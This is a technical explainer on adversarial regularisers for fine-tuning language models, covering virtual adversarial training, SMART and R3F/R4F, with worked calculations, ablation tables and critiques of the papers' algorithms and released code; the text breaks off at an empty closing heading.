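# Adversarial regularisers for fine-tuning language models: SMART, R3F and the trade between clean accuracy and robustness

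## What is an adversarial regulariser, and why add one to fine-tuning?

An adversarial regulariser is an extra term in the training objective that grows when a small change to an input causes a large change in the model's prediction. Minimising it makes predictions steadier around the training examples. For language models, the small change is usually made to the embeddings (the vectors of numbers that represent words inside the model) rather than to the words themselves. The best-known versions were developed for BERT-type models, the text classifiers that dominated the field around 2019. *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) searches for the small change that moves the prediction most. *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) introduces R3F, which replaces that search with random noise.

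### Why fine-tuning needs a regulariser

Fine-tuning is the second of two training stages. In the first, pre-training, a model such as BERT learns general patterns of language from a large amount of unlabelled text. In fine-tuning, a developer replaces the model's top layer with one suited to a particular task and continues training on labelled examples. Standard fine-tuning minimises only the task loss, which measures how badly the model's predictions match the labels.

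Labelled examples are often scarce. MRPC, a paraphrase-detection task from the GLUE benchmark, has about 3,700 of them for training, while the larger model that Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned has 356 million parameters. A model of that size can fit 3,700 examples in many ways, and it overfits when the fit depends on chance features of the sample and fails on new text. The usual countermeasures were small learning rates, few passes over the data and freezing some of the layers, all of which take a lot of trial and error. Aghajanyan and colleagues also point out that results vary widely between random seeds, and that the model loses general information from its pre-trained representations, a loss they call representational collapse.

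A regulariser counters overfitting by favouring some models over others. The regularisers in this report favour smooth models, which give nearly the same prediction for two inputs that are close together. To make this precise, we need a measure of closeness for inputs and another for predictions.

### Measuring small changes

Suppose we give a sentiment classifier the sentence "The acting was good". The model splits the text into tokens (say one per word) and looks up each token's vector in a table. If each vector holds 256 numbers, the sentence becomes a list $x$ of 1,024 numbers. The rest of the network turns $x$ into an output distribution, for instance 0.9 for "positive" and 0.1 for "negative".

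An embedding-space perturbation $\delta$ is another list of 1,024 numbers, which the training procedure adds to $x$. A norm $\|\delta\|$ measures its size, and the perturbation radius $\epsilon$ caps that size. The perturbations with $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$ form a norm ball around the sentence. The $L_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line length, whereas the $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number. An $L_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon$ lets all 1,024 numbers move by $\epsilon$ at once, which gives $\delta$ an $L_2$ length of $32\epsilon$. Two papers with different norms can therefore report the same $\epsilon$ and allow very different perturbations.

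For predictions, the standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose a perturbation shifts the prediction for our sentence from $P = (0.9, 0.1)$ to $Q = (0.6, 0.4)$. Then $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ is about 0.23 and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is about 0.31 (with natural logarithms). Because the value depends on the direction, SMART and R3F use the symmetrised KL divergence, which is the sum of the two, about 0.54 here. The classifier still predicts "positive" after the perturbation, but the divergence reflects its drop in confidence.

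### Adversarial training and the min-max objective

The idea of training against small perturbations came from image recognition. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) studied inputs that look unchanged to a person but that a network misclassifies. They argued that many tiny changes add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, changing every input by $\epsilon$, each with the sign of its weight, shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. With 1,024 inputs and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the shift is about $10m$. If the signs were random, the changes would mostly cancel, and with weights of equal size the typical shift would be only about $0.3m$.

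This gave them an attack that needs little compute, the fast gradient sign method, which takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. They then trained a network on a mixture of ordinary and attacked images of handwritten digits. The error rate on ordinary test images fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network trained the same way averaged 0.78%. On attacked images, the error rate fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

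Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the procedure into a general form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y$ for the correct label and $L$ for the task loss. The inner maximisation finds the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the model against it. The inner problem can't be solved exactly for a neural network, so they approximate it with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes an ascent step (a gradient step on $\delta$ that raises the loss) and pulls $\delta$ back into the ball if it has left. Goodfellow and colleagues' method amounts to doing this once.

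The min-max form is appealing because it expresses a security goal. If the loss is small for every $\delta$ in the ball, no attack that stays inside the ball can succeed. This guarantee holds only if the inner search has found the worst case. Mądry and colleagues had experimental support for that but no proof. In their experiments, searches from many random starting points ended at very similar loss values.

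### Why researchers perturb embeddings and not words

A slightly altered image is still an image, but a slightly altered word vector generally does not correspond to any word. The gradient may show that moving the vector for "good" slightly in some direction would raise the loss, even though no word can be substituted to make that move. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), a framework for evaluating adversarial examples in text, gives this as the reason why gradient attacks from the image literature do not carry over directly to text.

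An attacker can move to a nearby real word. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues did this with film reviews in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), choosing each replacement from a 10,000-word dictionary to best match the gradient's direction. They made their classifier wrong on all 2,000 of its training reviews, but they had to change about 9 words in an average review of 71, and a reader would probably notice changes to one word in eight.

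A small edit can also reverse a sentence's meaning. Inserting "not" into our example gives "The acting was not good", and Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) make the same point about the word in general in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*. Their attack nevertheless uses gradients to optimise a probability distribution over the vocabulary at each position. It feeds the model the corresponding weighted average of embeddings and samples real words at the end. The attack cut BERT's accuracy on a news-classification task to 2.5%. Gradient search over text is therefore feasible but still hard. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, still cites discrete tokens as an obstacle to transferring the image framework, along with the fact that these models generate text one token at a time.

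Training, however, does not require adversarial examples to be readable sentences. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) say they want the effects of adversarial training, not the examples themselves. They keep the min-max objective and let $x$ be the sentence's embeddings. This also avoids having to decide whether a replacement word preserves the label, which they believed still required human judges. The method instead assumes that adding a small enough vector to the embeddings does not change the correct answer.

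### Penalising the change in the prediction

The min-max objective contains the label $y$, so it applies only to labelled examples. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, removed that requirement by comparing the perturbed prediction with the model's own prediction on the clean input. In the notation above, their objective is

$$\min_\theta \; L(\theta) + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_x \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x; \hat\theta)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x+\delta; \theta)\big) \right],$$

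where $L(\theta)$ is the ordinary task loss, $\hat\theta$ is a frozen copy of the current parameters, and the regularisation weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. In the later and fuller account, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, explain the name: the model's current output stands in for the missing label as a "virtual" one.

In the running example the penalty is 0.23, whatever the true label. It can therefore be computed without labels, but it doesn't measure correctness. If the sentence were sarcastic and its label "negative", adversarial training would push the perturbed prediction towards "negative", while the penalty would pull it back towards 0.9 for "positive". A classifier that answered 50/50 to everything would have a penalty of zero. Only the task loss trains the model towards correct answers, so $\lambda$ must be small enough that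 the penalty doesn't overwhelm it.

The divergence is at its minimum of zero when $\delta = 0$, so the gradient there is also zero and gives no direction in which to search for the worst $\delta$. Miyato and colleagues therefore start from a tiny random vector, compute the gradient at that point and rescale it to length $\epsilon$. This is one round of the power method, which approximates the direction in which the divergence curves upward most steeply. One round was enough in their experiments, and computing the whole penalty takes at most three forward and backward passes through the network.

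Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) extended adversarial training to language in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. They applied both the label-based loss and the label-free penalty to word embeddings in an LSTM, a recurrent network that preceded BERT. They also normalised the embeddings, because otherwise the model could make any fixed perturbation negligible by learning very large vectors. The test errors on the IMDB film reviews, with 25,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled training texts, were as follows.

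| Training method | Data used for the perturbation term | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 7.39% |
| Random noise | labelled | 7.20% |
| Adversarial training | labelled | 6.21% |
| Random noise | labelled and unlabelled | 6.78% |
| Virtual adversarial training | labelled and unlabelled | 5.91% |

The fair comparisons are between rows that use the same data. With labelled data only, random noise achieved 0.19 of the 1.18 percentage points gained from adversarial training. With the unlabelled reviews added, it achieved about two fifths of the gain (0.61 of 1.48 points). Searching for a bad direction clearly helped, but random noise also helped somewhat, and R3F later relied on this.

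In the baseline model's word embeddings, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", presumably because the two adjectives modify the same nouns, so pre-training had placed them close together. After adversarial training "bad" fell to 19th, and after virtual adversarial training to 21st. A small change to the embeddings of "The acting was good" was then less likely to bring them close to those of "The acting was bad".

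The penalty could also reduce accuracy. On Rotten Tomatoes, a dataset of film-review snippets with fewer than 10,000 labelled training examples and millions of unlabelled ones, virtual adversarial training raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%. Miyato and colleagues suspected that the penalty on the unlabelled text had overwhelmed the task loss. Such a failure would be expected, because a model can satisfy the penalty without predicting the right labels. Adding the label-based adversarial loss reduced the error to 16.6%.

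SMART applied the label-free penalty to BERT and its successors. Jiang and colleagues trace their regulariser to virtual adversarial training and believe they were the first to use it for fine-tuning pre-trained language models. This is true only in a narrow sense, since the 2016 LSTM was also pre-trained as a language model before it was trained with the penalty. SMART was new in using the penalty with large general-purpose models and small labelled datasets.

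### Better generalisation or resistance to an attacker

Research on adversarial regularisers has two different aims, both often called "robustness". One is generalisation, where a developer with little data wants fewer errors on ordinary new inputs. Clean accuracy measures this as accuracy on unmodified inputs from the training distribution. The other is security, where someone chooses inputs to cause errors. Robust accuracy measures this as accuracy on inputs that a specified attack has altered.

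Goodfellow and colleagues reported progress on both robustness and regularisation in one paper, which may be part of why the two are so easily confused. Later image work was more explicit about which goal came first. *Regularizing deep networks using efficient layerwise adversarial training* (2017) describes earlier methods as aiming at robustness, with some regularisation as a by-product, and presents its own method as aiming at regularisation, with some robustness as a by-product. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the paper for a software library of attacks and defences, notes that the virtual adversarial method is meant to produce training samples that make a model smoother, not to cause misclassification.

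A method can achieve one of the two aims without the other. Zhu and colleagues note that adversarial training had lowered image classifiers' clean accuracy by as much as 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet, but had tended to improve language models' accuracy. Random noise lowered the error on ordinary IMDB reviews, but when Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on noisy images, the attack still fooled them between 86% and 90% of the time, about as often as it fooled a network trained without noise. These results come from different tasks and models, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to infer one kind of robustness from the other.

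Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow proposed their method "exclusively as a means of regularizing a text classifier", because a perturbed embedding matches no word and an attacker, who has to type actual words, presumably cannot reach the embedding layer.

SMART and R3F were designed mainly for the first aim. Jiang and colleagues present their penalty as a way to prevent overfitting on small datasets, though they acknowledge that TRADES, a defence for image classifiers, had used the same kind of regulariser against adversarial examples. Aghajanyan and colleagues wanted fine-tuning that was stable, needed little compute and kept more of what the model had learned in pre-training. Higher GLUE scores are evidence that the methods meet these goals, but they come from unmodified sentences, so they don't show how well either method resists an attacker.

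## How does SMART work?

In SMART, Jiang and colleagues add two terms to the task loss. The first is a smoothness penalty, a variant of the virtual adversarial penalty described above. The second, from Bregman proximal point optimisation, penalises large changes in the model's predictions from one update to the next.

### The smoothness penalty

Let $x_i$ be the embeddings of the $i$-th of $n$ training sentences and $f(x_i;\theta)$ the model's output for it. The regularised objective is

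$$\min_\theta \; L(\theta) + \lambda \, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\tilde x_i - x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell_s\big(f(\tilde x_i;\theta),\, f(x_i;\theta)\big).$$

The loss $\ell_s$ is the symmetrised KL divergence for classification and the squared difference for regression, where the model outputs a single number. In the GLUE task STS-B, for example, the model scores how similar two sentences are. If a perturbation moves the score from 3.8 to 3.6, the penalty is $0.2^2 = 0.04$.

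SMART's formula differs from virtual adversarial training in three ways. It adds the divergences in both directions, and it measures perturbations in the $L_\infty$ norm. It also doesn't freeze the prediction on the clean input, so training can shrink the penalty by moving either prediction towards the other.

Take the sentence "The acting was good" again. Suppose the classifier's output is (0.9, 0.1) on the clean embeddings and (0.8, 0.2) at the worst point in the ball. The two divergences are

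$$0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.8} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.037, \qquad 0.8\ln\tfrac{0.8}{0.9} + 0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.1} \approx 0.044,$$

and their sum is about 0.081. If the correct label is "positive", the usual task loss (cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label) is $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$. Jiang and colleagues used $\lambda$ values of 1, 3 and 5.

| $\lambda$ | Added by the penalty | Total loss | Penalty's share of the total |
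|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.081 | 0.186 | 43% |
| 3 | 0.243 | 0.349 | 70% |
| 5 | 0.405 | 0.511 | 79% |

A more cautious model might give "positive" a probability of 0.85 on the clean sentence and 0.82 on the perturbed one. Its task loss is higher, at 0.163, but its penalty is only about 0.007 before weighting. Its total loss is lower than the first model's at all three values of $\lambda$, even though the first model would score better under standard fine-tuning. On this sentence, then, the penalty favours steadier predictions over higher confidence.

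Jiang and colleagues describe the penalty as a measure of local Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast the output can change as the input moves away from a given point. They compare it to a criterion from robust statistics for how strongly an estimate depends on the value of one data point. The penalty is local in that it directly constrains the model only in small balls around the training sentences.

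### One training step

The maximum in the objective has no closed-form solution, so the algorithm approximates it for each batch of sentences.

1. **Random start.** Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in each sentence's embeddings.
2. **Ascent step.** Compute the gradient of $\ell_s$ with respect to the perturbed embeddings, divide it by its largest absolute entry, multiply by the ascent rate $\eta$ and add the result to the perturbed embeddings.
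3. **Projection.** Wherever a number now lies more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, move it back to a distance of exactly $\epsilon$.
4. **Parameter update.** Hold the perturbation fixed and change $\theta$ with one step of Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, so as to reduce the task loss, the smoothness penalty and the proximal term.

The noise in step 1 is necessary because the gradient of the divergence is zero at the clean input, as in virtual adversarial training. The algorithm printed in the paper has an indexing error. Read literally, it keeps the parameters from before the last Adam step. Since the paper uses one Adam step per round, a literal implementation would never change the model.

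Jiang and colleagues set $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, $\sigma = 10^{-5}$ and $\eta = 10^{-3}$, with a single ascent step. The ascent rate $\eta$ is a hundred times the radius $\epsilon$. Ignoring the random start, suppose the gradient has entries 2.0, −0.5 and 0.01. Dividing by the largest entry gives 1, −0.25 and 0.005. Multiplying by $\eta$ gives moves of $10^{-3}$, $-2.5\times10^{-4}$ and $5\times10^{-6}$. The projection reduces the first two to $10^{-5}$ and $-10^{-5}$ and leaves the third unchanged.

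Any coordinate whose gradient exceeds about 1% of the largest gradient entry generally ends up on the boundary of the ball. The random start shifts this threshold slightly, and a coordinate that starts at one edge needs 2% to reach the opposite edge. For most purposes, though, the search uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it is close to the fast gradient sign method started from a random point.

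One step may be enough in a ball this small. A two-class prediction depends on a single number, the log-odds $\ln(p/(1-p))$. If the log-odds change roughly linearly across the ball, the gradient of the divergence lies along the same line from every starting point, and following it in either direction leads to a corner of the ball where the change is close to the largest possible. With three or more classes, the direction can depend on the random start, so one step is more likely to miss the worst case and give a penalty smaller than the true maximum.

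### How much a perturbation of 0.00001 can do

The worked example assumed the perturbation moved the prediction from 0.9 to 0.8. For a perturbation of the stated radius to do that, the model's output would have to change very steeply with its input.

Suppose the log-odds change by 0.1 for each unit of change in any of the sentence's 1,024 embedding numbers. Moving all of them by $10^{-5}$ in the worst direction then changes the log-odds by about 0.001. For small changes, the symmetrised KL divergence is roughly $p(1-p)$ times the square of the change in log-odds. With $p = 0.9$, that is $0.09 \times 10^{-6}$, or about $10^{-7}$, which is negligible next to a task loss of 0.105 even with $\lambda = 5$. Lowering the probability from 0.9 to 0.8 takes a log-odds change of 0.81. For the same perturbation to cause that change, the log-odds would have to be about 800 times more sensitive to the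 embedding numbers.

Longer inputs raise the penalty somewhat. BERT-base represents each token with 768 numbers, so a 40-token input with the same slopes would have a penalty of about $10^{-4}$. The slope of 0.1 is invented, and real slopes vary between models and sentences. But a penalty computed at this radius seems unlikely to influence training much unless the fine-tuned models are far steeper than this.

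### What the released code does

The code that Jiang and colleagues released computes the perturbation differently from the algorithm. It starts from the same random noise and takes a gradient, but multiplies the raw gradient by $\eta$ without first dividing by the largest entry. It then adds the noise and divides each token's sum by that sum's largest entry. It does no projection. The code has a parameter named epsilon, with a default of $10^{-6}$, but only adds it to the denominator to prevent division by zero.

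Suppose, for example, that a token's noise entries are $1\times10^{-5}$, $-2\times10^{-5}$ and $0.5\times10^{-5}$, and the gradient term is too small to matter. The code divides them by $2.1\times10^{-5}$ and gets 0.48, −0.95 and 0.24. The largest entry for each token is always close to 1 in absolute value, about 100,000 times the radius given in the paper.

The perturbation's direction also differs between the published algorithm and the code. In the published algorithm, the gradient determines the direction because the normalised step of $10^{-3}$ is much larger than the noise of $10^{-5}$. The code multiplies the gradient by $\eta = 10^{-3}$ without normalising it first. Near the clean input the divergence is almost flat, so the gradient is tiny, roughly the curvature of the divergence multiplied by the noise. The curvature would therefore have to be around 1,000 for the gradient term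 to match the noise. With the illustrative slopes above, the curvature in the steepest direction is about 0.9 for the short sentence and 28 for the 40-token input. The gradient term would then change the noise by less than 0.1% for the short sentence and less than 3% for the longer input. Under those assumptions, the "adversarial" perturbation is very nearly random noise, scaled up until its largest entry is about 1.

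Schneider's *smart_pytorch* (2022), an independent implementation, has the same update rule and defaults. It describes its epsilon of $10^{-6}$ as a constraint on the noise norm, but here too epsilon appears only in a denominator. The package's usage example passes 10 random numbers through a single linear layer and prints a squared-error penalty of 0.092. PyTorch, the library it is built on, initialises the weights of such a layer between about −0.32 and 0.32. If each input could move by at most $10^{-6}$, no output could move by more than about $3\times10^{-6}$, and the penalty could not exceed about $10^{-11}$. Perturbations of size about 1 would explain the printed value.

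The repository's README, reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (2019), lists SMART among the papers behind the package and gives a command that turns on its adversarial training. The published results came from large, mostly random perturbations if the experiments ran on this code, or from a search inside a very small ball if they ran on a version that follows the printed algorithm. Either way, a developer who implements SMART from the paper will train with a different penalty from one who installs the released package, even if both report $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$.

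### The Bregman proximal term

The second part of SMART controls the parameter updates. At update $t+1$, the basic version of the method chooses

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta \; F(\theta) + \mu\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_s\big(f(x_i;\theta),\, f(x_i;\theta_t)\big),$$

where $F$ is the task loss plus the smoothness penalty, and $\mu$ is a weight that Jiang and colleagues set to 1. The added term has the same $\ell_s$ as before but a different comparison. The smoothness penalty compares one model's predictions on two inputs, while the proximal term compares two models' predictions on one input. If the previous model gave our sentence (0.9, 0.1) and a candidate update gives it (0.8, 0.2), the term adds 0.081 to that sentence's loss.

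Proximal point methods are a classical family of optimisation methods. They replace one hard minimisation with a sequence of easier ones, each tied to the previous solution. The most familiar version ties the parameters themselves, through the squared distance $\|\theta-\theta_t\|_2^2$. In a neural network this is a poor guide to what an update does, because a given change in the weights can leave the predictions almost untouched or alter them completely. Measuring the change in the predictions avoids the problem. (The name is slightly loose. Bregman divergences are a family of distance-like measures that includes the squared distance and the ordinary KL divergence, but not the symmetrised one. Nothing in the method depends on this.)

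Jiang and colleagues intend the term to prevent aggressive updates and so preserve what the model learned in pre-training. The basic version can do this only indirectly, because the reference point moves with the model. It limits how much the predictions change at each step, but many small steps can still carry them far from where they started.

When each round has a single Adam step, as in SMART's experiments, the basic version of the proximal term would contribute nothing to the update, apart from random effects such as dropout (switching off parts of the network at random during training). The step starts at $\theta = \theta_t$, where the two models are identical, so the term is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero.

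The version in the algorithm avoids this by replacing $\theta_t$ with a moving average of past parameters,

$$\tilde\theta_t = (1-\beta)\,\theta_t + \beta\,\tilde\theta_{t-1}.$$

The average lags behind the current model, so the two make different predictions and the term has a gradient from early in training. In semi-supervised learning, the same construction is called Mean Teacher. Jiang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.99 for the first 10% of updates and 0.999 afterwards, so the average covers roughly the last 100 and the last 1,000 updates, respectively.

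A thousand updates covers much more of fine-tuning on a small dataset than on a large one. RTE, a GLUE task on whether one sentence follows from another, has about 2,500 training examples. With a batch size of 32 and the maximum of six passes over the data, fine-tuning takes about 470 updates. The average starts at the initial parameters, which still make up about 40% of it at the end. On MNLI, a similar task with 393,000 examples, the same settings give about 74,000 updates, and the initial parameters' share of the average becomes negligible early on. The proximal term therefore pulls an RTE model towards its pre-trained parameters throughout fine-tuning, but for most of fine-tuning it pulls an MNLI model only towards that model's own recent parameters.

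A developer who annotated Jiang and colleagues' code found no implementation of the proximal term in it, so users of the released package may be training with only the smoothness penalty.

### Which part produces the gain?

To measure the effect of each of the two parts, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on five GLUE tasks, removing one part at a time by setting its weight to zero. They report scores on the development sets, which are held-out examples with public labels.

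| Task | Standard fine-tuning | SMART | Without the smoothness penalty ($\lambda = 0$) | Without the proximal term ($\mu = 0$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5 | 85.6 | 84.8 | 85.4 |
| RTE | 63.5 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 71.2 |
| QNLI | 91.1 | 91.7 | 91.3 | 91.6 |
| SST | 92.9 | 93.0 | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| MRPC | 89.0 | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.2 |

The paper labels the scores for all five tasks as accuracy, but the MRPC row is presumably F1, which combines precision and recall. Its figures for standard fine-tuning and SMART match the F1 scores in the paper's main results.

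The smoothness penalty contributes more to SMART's gains than the proximal term does. On MNLI, the penalty alone raises accuracy by 0.9 points and the proximal term alone by 0.3, while the two together add 1.1. Across the five tasks, removing the smoothness penalty lowers scores by 0.2 to 0.8 points, and removing the proximal term lowers them by at most 0.2.

On RTE, by contrast, the smoothness penalty alone gives the whole gain of 7.7 points, and the proximal term alone gives 7.3. Jiang and colleagues conclude from the ablation that the two components complement each other, which fits MNLI, where the separate gains roughly add up, better than RTE, where either component can nearly replace the other. The most likely explanation is that standard fine-tuning overfits badly on RTE's 2,500 examples and either component corrects most of the overfitting. The proximal term may do so well here because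 its slow moving average keeps the model close to its pre-trained state on such a small dataset. MRPC, with 3,700 training examples, shows a milder version of the same pattern, with gains of 2.2 and 1.8 points from the separate components and 2.3 from both.

The differences are also small in absolute terms. RTE's development set has 277 sentence pairs, so the 0.4 points between SMART and the version without the smoothness penalty amount to one pair, and the full gain of 7.7 points to 21. The table gives one number per setting, with no spread across random seeds. SMART also has an extra hyperparameter to tune, $\lambda$, and if Jiang and colleagues picked the best value for each task by its development score, part of the gain could come from having more attempts. The rankings on MNLI and the size of the RTE gain are probably real, but a gap of 0.1 or 0.2 points is too small to interpret.

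Jiang and colleagues also compared RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with and without SMART on MNLI's development set, which has five human annotations per example. They grouped the examples by how far the annotators agreed. SMART improved both accuracy and the match between the model's probabilities and the spread of human answers, and the improvement was larger where the annotators disagreed more. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the penalty favoured a less confident model. However, the comparison used the complete method, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the smoothness penalty and how much from the proximal term.

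The ablation also does not isolate the effect of the adversarial search. Setting $\lambda$ to zero removes both the search and the penalty, so the 0.8 points lost on MNLI could come from losing the worst-case direction or from no longer penalising changes under perturbation. Separating the two would take another run that keeps the penalty but replaces the ascent step with random noise. This comparison is more important because the perturbations in the released code may already be mostly random. It also matters for compute, because the search needs an extra forward and backward pass at every update, which R3F avoids.

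## How do R3F and R4F replace the adversary with random noise?

R3F keeps SMART's smoothness penalty but drops the search for the worst perturbation. At each update it adds random noise to the embeddings and penalises the resulting change in the prediction. Aghajanyan and colleagues also propose R4F, which adds a constraint on the layer that produces the prediction.

### The R3F loss

It helps to split the classifier into two parts. The encoder $f$ turns the sentence's embeddings $x$ into a representation, a vector that summarises the sentence. The classification head $g$ is the small top part that turns this vector into an output distribution. The R3F loss is

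$$L(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_S\big(g(f(x))\,\|\,g(f(x+z))\big), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)\ \text{ or }\ z \sim \mathcal{U}(-\sigma,\sigma),$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_S$ is the symmetrised KL divergence. Every number in $z$ is an independent random draw, either from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ or from a uniform distribution between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$.

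Aghajanyan and colleagues fixed $\sigma$ at $10^{-5}$ in all their experiments and chose the type of noise and the weight $\lambda$ by search. On GLUE they tried $\lambda$ values of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5, and left out STS-B because it is a regression task, for which the KL divergence is undefined. For summarisation they tried values between 0.001 and 0.1.

"Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse" motivates the R3F loss with trust-region methods, which limit how far each update can move a model. Ideally, the loss would constrain the KL divergence between the distributions of representations before and after each update. That quantity cannot be computed, so the paper simplifies SMART's smoothness penalty instead. But in SMART the proximal term limits the updates, and R3F has no equivalent. A model could therefore satisfy the R3F penalty by becoming very smooth while still moving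 far from its pre-trained state.

### R4F's constraint on the head

A function $g$ is 1-Lipschitz if its outputs are never further apart than its inputs, that is, if $\|g(u)-g(v)\| \le \|u-v\|$ for all $u$ and $v$. A linear layer with weight matrix $W$ stretches distances by at most the largest singular value of $W$. R4F uses spectral normalisation, which divides each of the head's weight matrices by its largest singular value. For example, a matrix with singular values 4 and 1 becomes one with singular values 1 and 0.25.

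R4F's constraint on the head probably helps because, without it, a model can reduce the R3F penalty by shrinking the head's weights. This makes every prediction less confident but leaves the encoder as sensitive to noise as before. Spectral normalisation holds the largest singular value of the head's weight matrix at 1, so the model has to reduce the penalty mainly by changing the encoder.

In an appendix, Aghajanyan and colleagues make the stronger claim that with a 1-Lipschitz head, a small change in the output distribution guarantees a small change in the representation. Their argument doesn't seem to work. It uses the determinant of $W$, but only square matrices have determinants, and the last layer of a two-class RoBERTa-large model maps 1,024 numbers to 2. The representation can therefore move in at least 1,022 independent directions without changing the output. The claimed inequality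 is also reversed. By the data-processing inequality, applying the same function to two distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them. So the output divergence is a lower bound on the divergence between representations, but R4F needs an upper bound.

R4F does not apply to text generation, where the method treats the head as having no weights of its own. On classification, Aghajanyan and colleagues found no experimental setting that showed which of R3F and R4F was better.

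### Average sensitivity and worst-case sensitivity

For small perturbations, we can work out exactly how random noise differs from an adversary. Let $p_k$ be the probability of class $k$ on the clean input and $q_k$ its probability after the perturbation. Adding the KL divergences in the two directions gives

$$\mathrm{KL}_S = \sum_k (p_k - q_k)\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

For small $z$, each probability changes by about $d_k = z^\top \nabla p_k$, where $\nabla p_k$ is its gradient with respect to the embeddings. The first factor is then $-d_k$ and the logarithm is about $-d_k/p_k$, so

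$$\mathrm{KL}_S \approx \sum_k \frac{d_k^2}{p_k} = z^\top G z, \qquad G = \sum_k \frac{1}{p_k}\,\nabla p_k \nabla p_k^\top.$$

The matrix $G$ is the Fisher information of the output with respect to the input. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in embedding space, and the eigenvalues $\gamma_1 \ge \gamma_2 \ge \dots \ge \gamma_n$ measure how sharply the prediction changes along each one. (Miyato and colleagues have an extra factor of ½ in their version because they use the KL divergence in one direction only.)

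With normal noise, the numbers in $z$ are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$. The cross terms average to zero, and the expected penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[z^\top G z] = \sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,G = \sigma^2(\gamma_1 + \gamma_2 + \dots + \gamma_n).$$

An adversary confined to an $L_2$ ball of radius $\epsilon$ puts the whole perturbation along the most sensitive direction, which gives $\epsilon^2\gamma_1$. It therefore penalises only the largest eigenvalue, while noise penalises the sum of the eigenvalues. Uniform noise has variance $\sigma^2/3$, so switching from normal to uniform noise at the same $\sigma$ has the same average effect as dividing $\lambda$ by three.

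Suppose the input has 1,000 dimensions and the prediction is sensitive to only one direction, with eigenvalue 100. Setting $1000\,\sigma^2 = \epsilon^2$ gives the noise the same expected squared length as an adversarial perturbation of length $\epsilon$. The average penalty under noise is then $0.1\,\epsilon^2$, compared with a worst-case penalty of $100\,\epsilon^2$, because on average only a thousandth of the noise's squared length lies along the sensitive direction.

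In this example, though, both penalties are proportional to the same eigenvalue, so a developer could multiply $\lambda$ by 1,000 and get the same penalty on average. The probabilities of $K$ classes sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero and $G$ has at most $K-1$ non-zero eigenvalues. A two-class task therefore has at most one. Six of the seven GLUE tasks in R3F's experiments have two classes, and the seventh, MNLI, has three. So for small perturbations, R3F's noise and an $L_2$ adversary penalise the same quantity on most of these tasks.

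The noise penalty and the worst-case penalty diverge when there are more classes. If $G$ has two non-zero eigenvalues, 100 and 20, reducing the smaller one to zero would cut the noise penalty by a sixth and leave the worst-case penalty unchanged. In text generation, where the model chooses among thousands of tokens at each position, $G$ can have many non-zero eigenvalues, and most of the noise penalty may come from directions that an adversary would ignore.

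SMART searches an $L_\infty$ ball, which is a cube, so its penalty depends on more than the largest eigenvalue. If $u$ is the unit vector along the only sensitive direction, the maximum over the cube is $\gamma_1\epsilon^2\big(\sum_i |u_i|\big)^2$. In the example this is $100\,\epsilon^2$ if $u$ lies along a single coordinate, and $100{,}000\,\epsilon^2$ if it spreads evenly over all 1,000. Normal noise with $\sigma = \epsilon$ gives an average of $100\,\epsilon^2$ in both cases. Jiang and colleagues chose $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ for SMART, the same value as R3F's $\sigma$, but in this example R3F's penalty can still be up to 1,000 times weaker.

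### Does the adversarial search help beyond the difference in scale?

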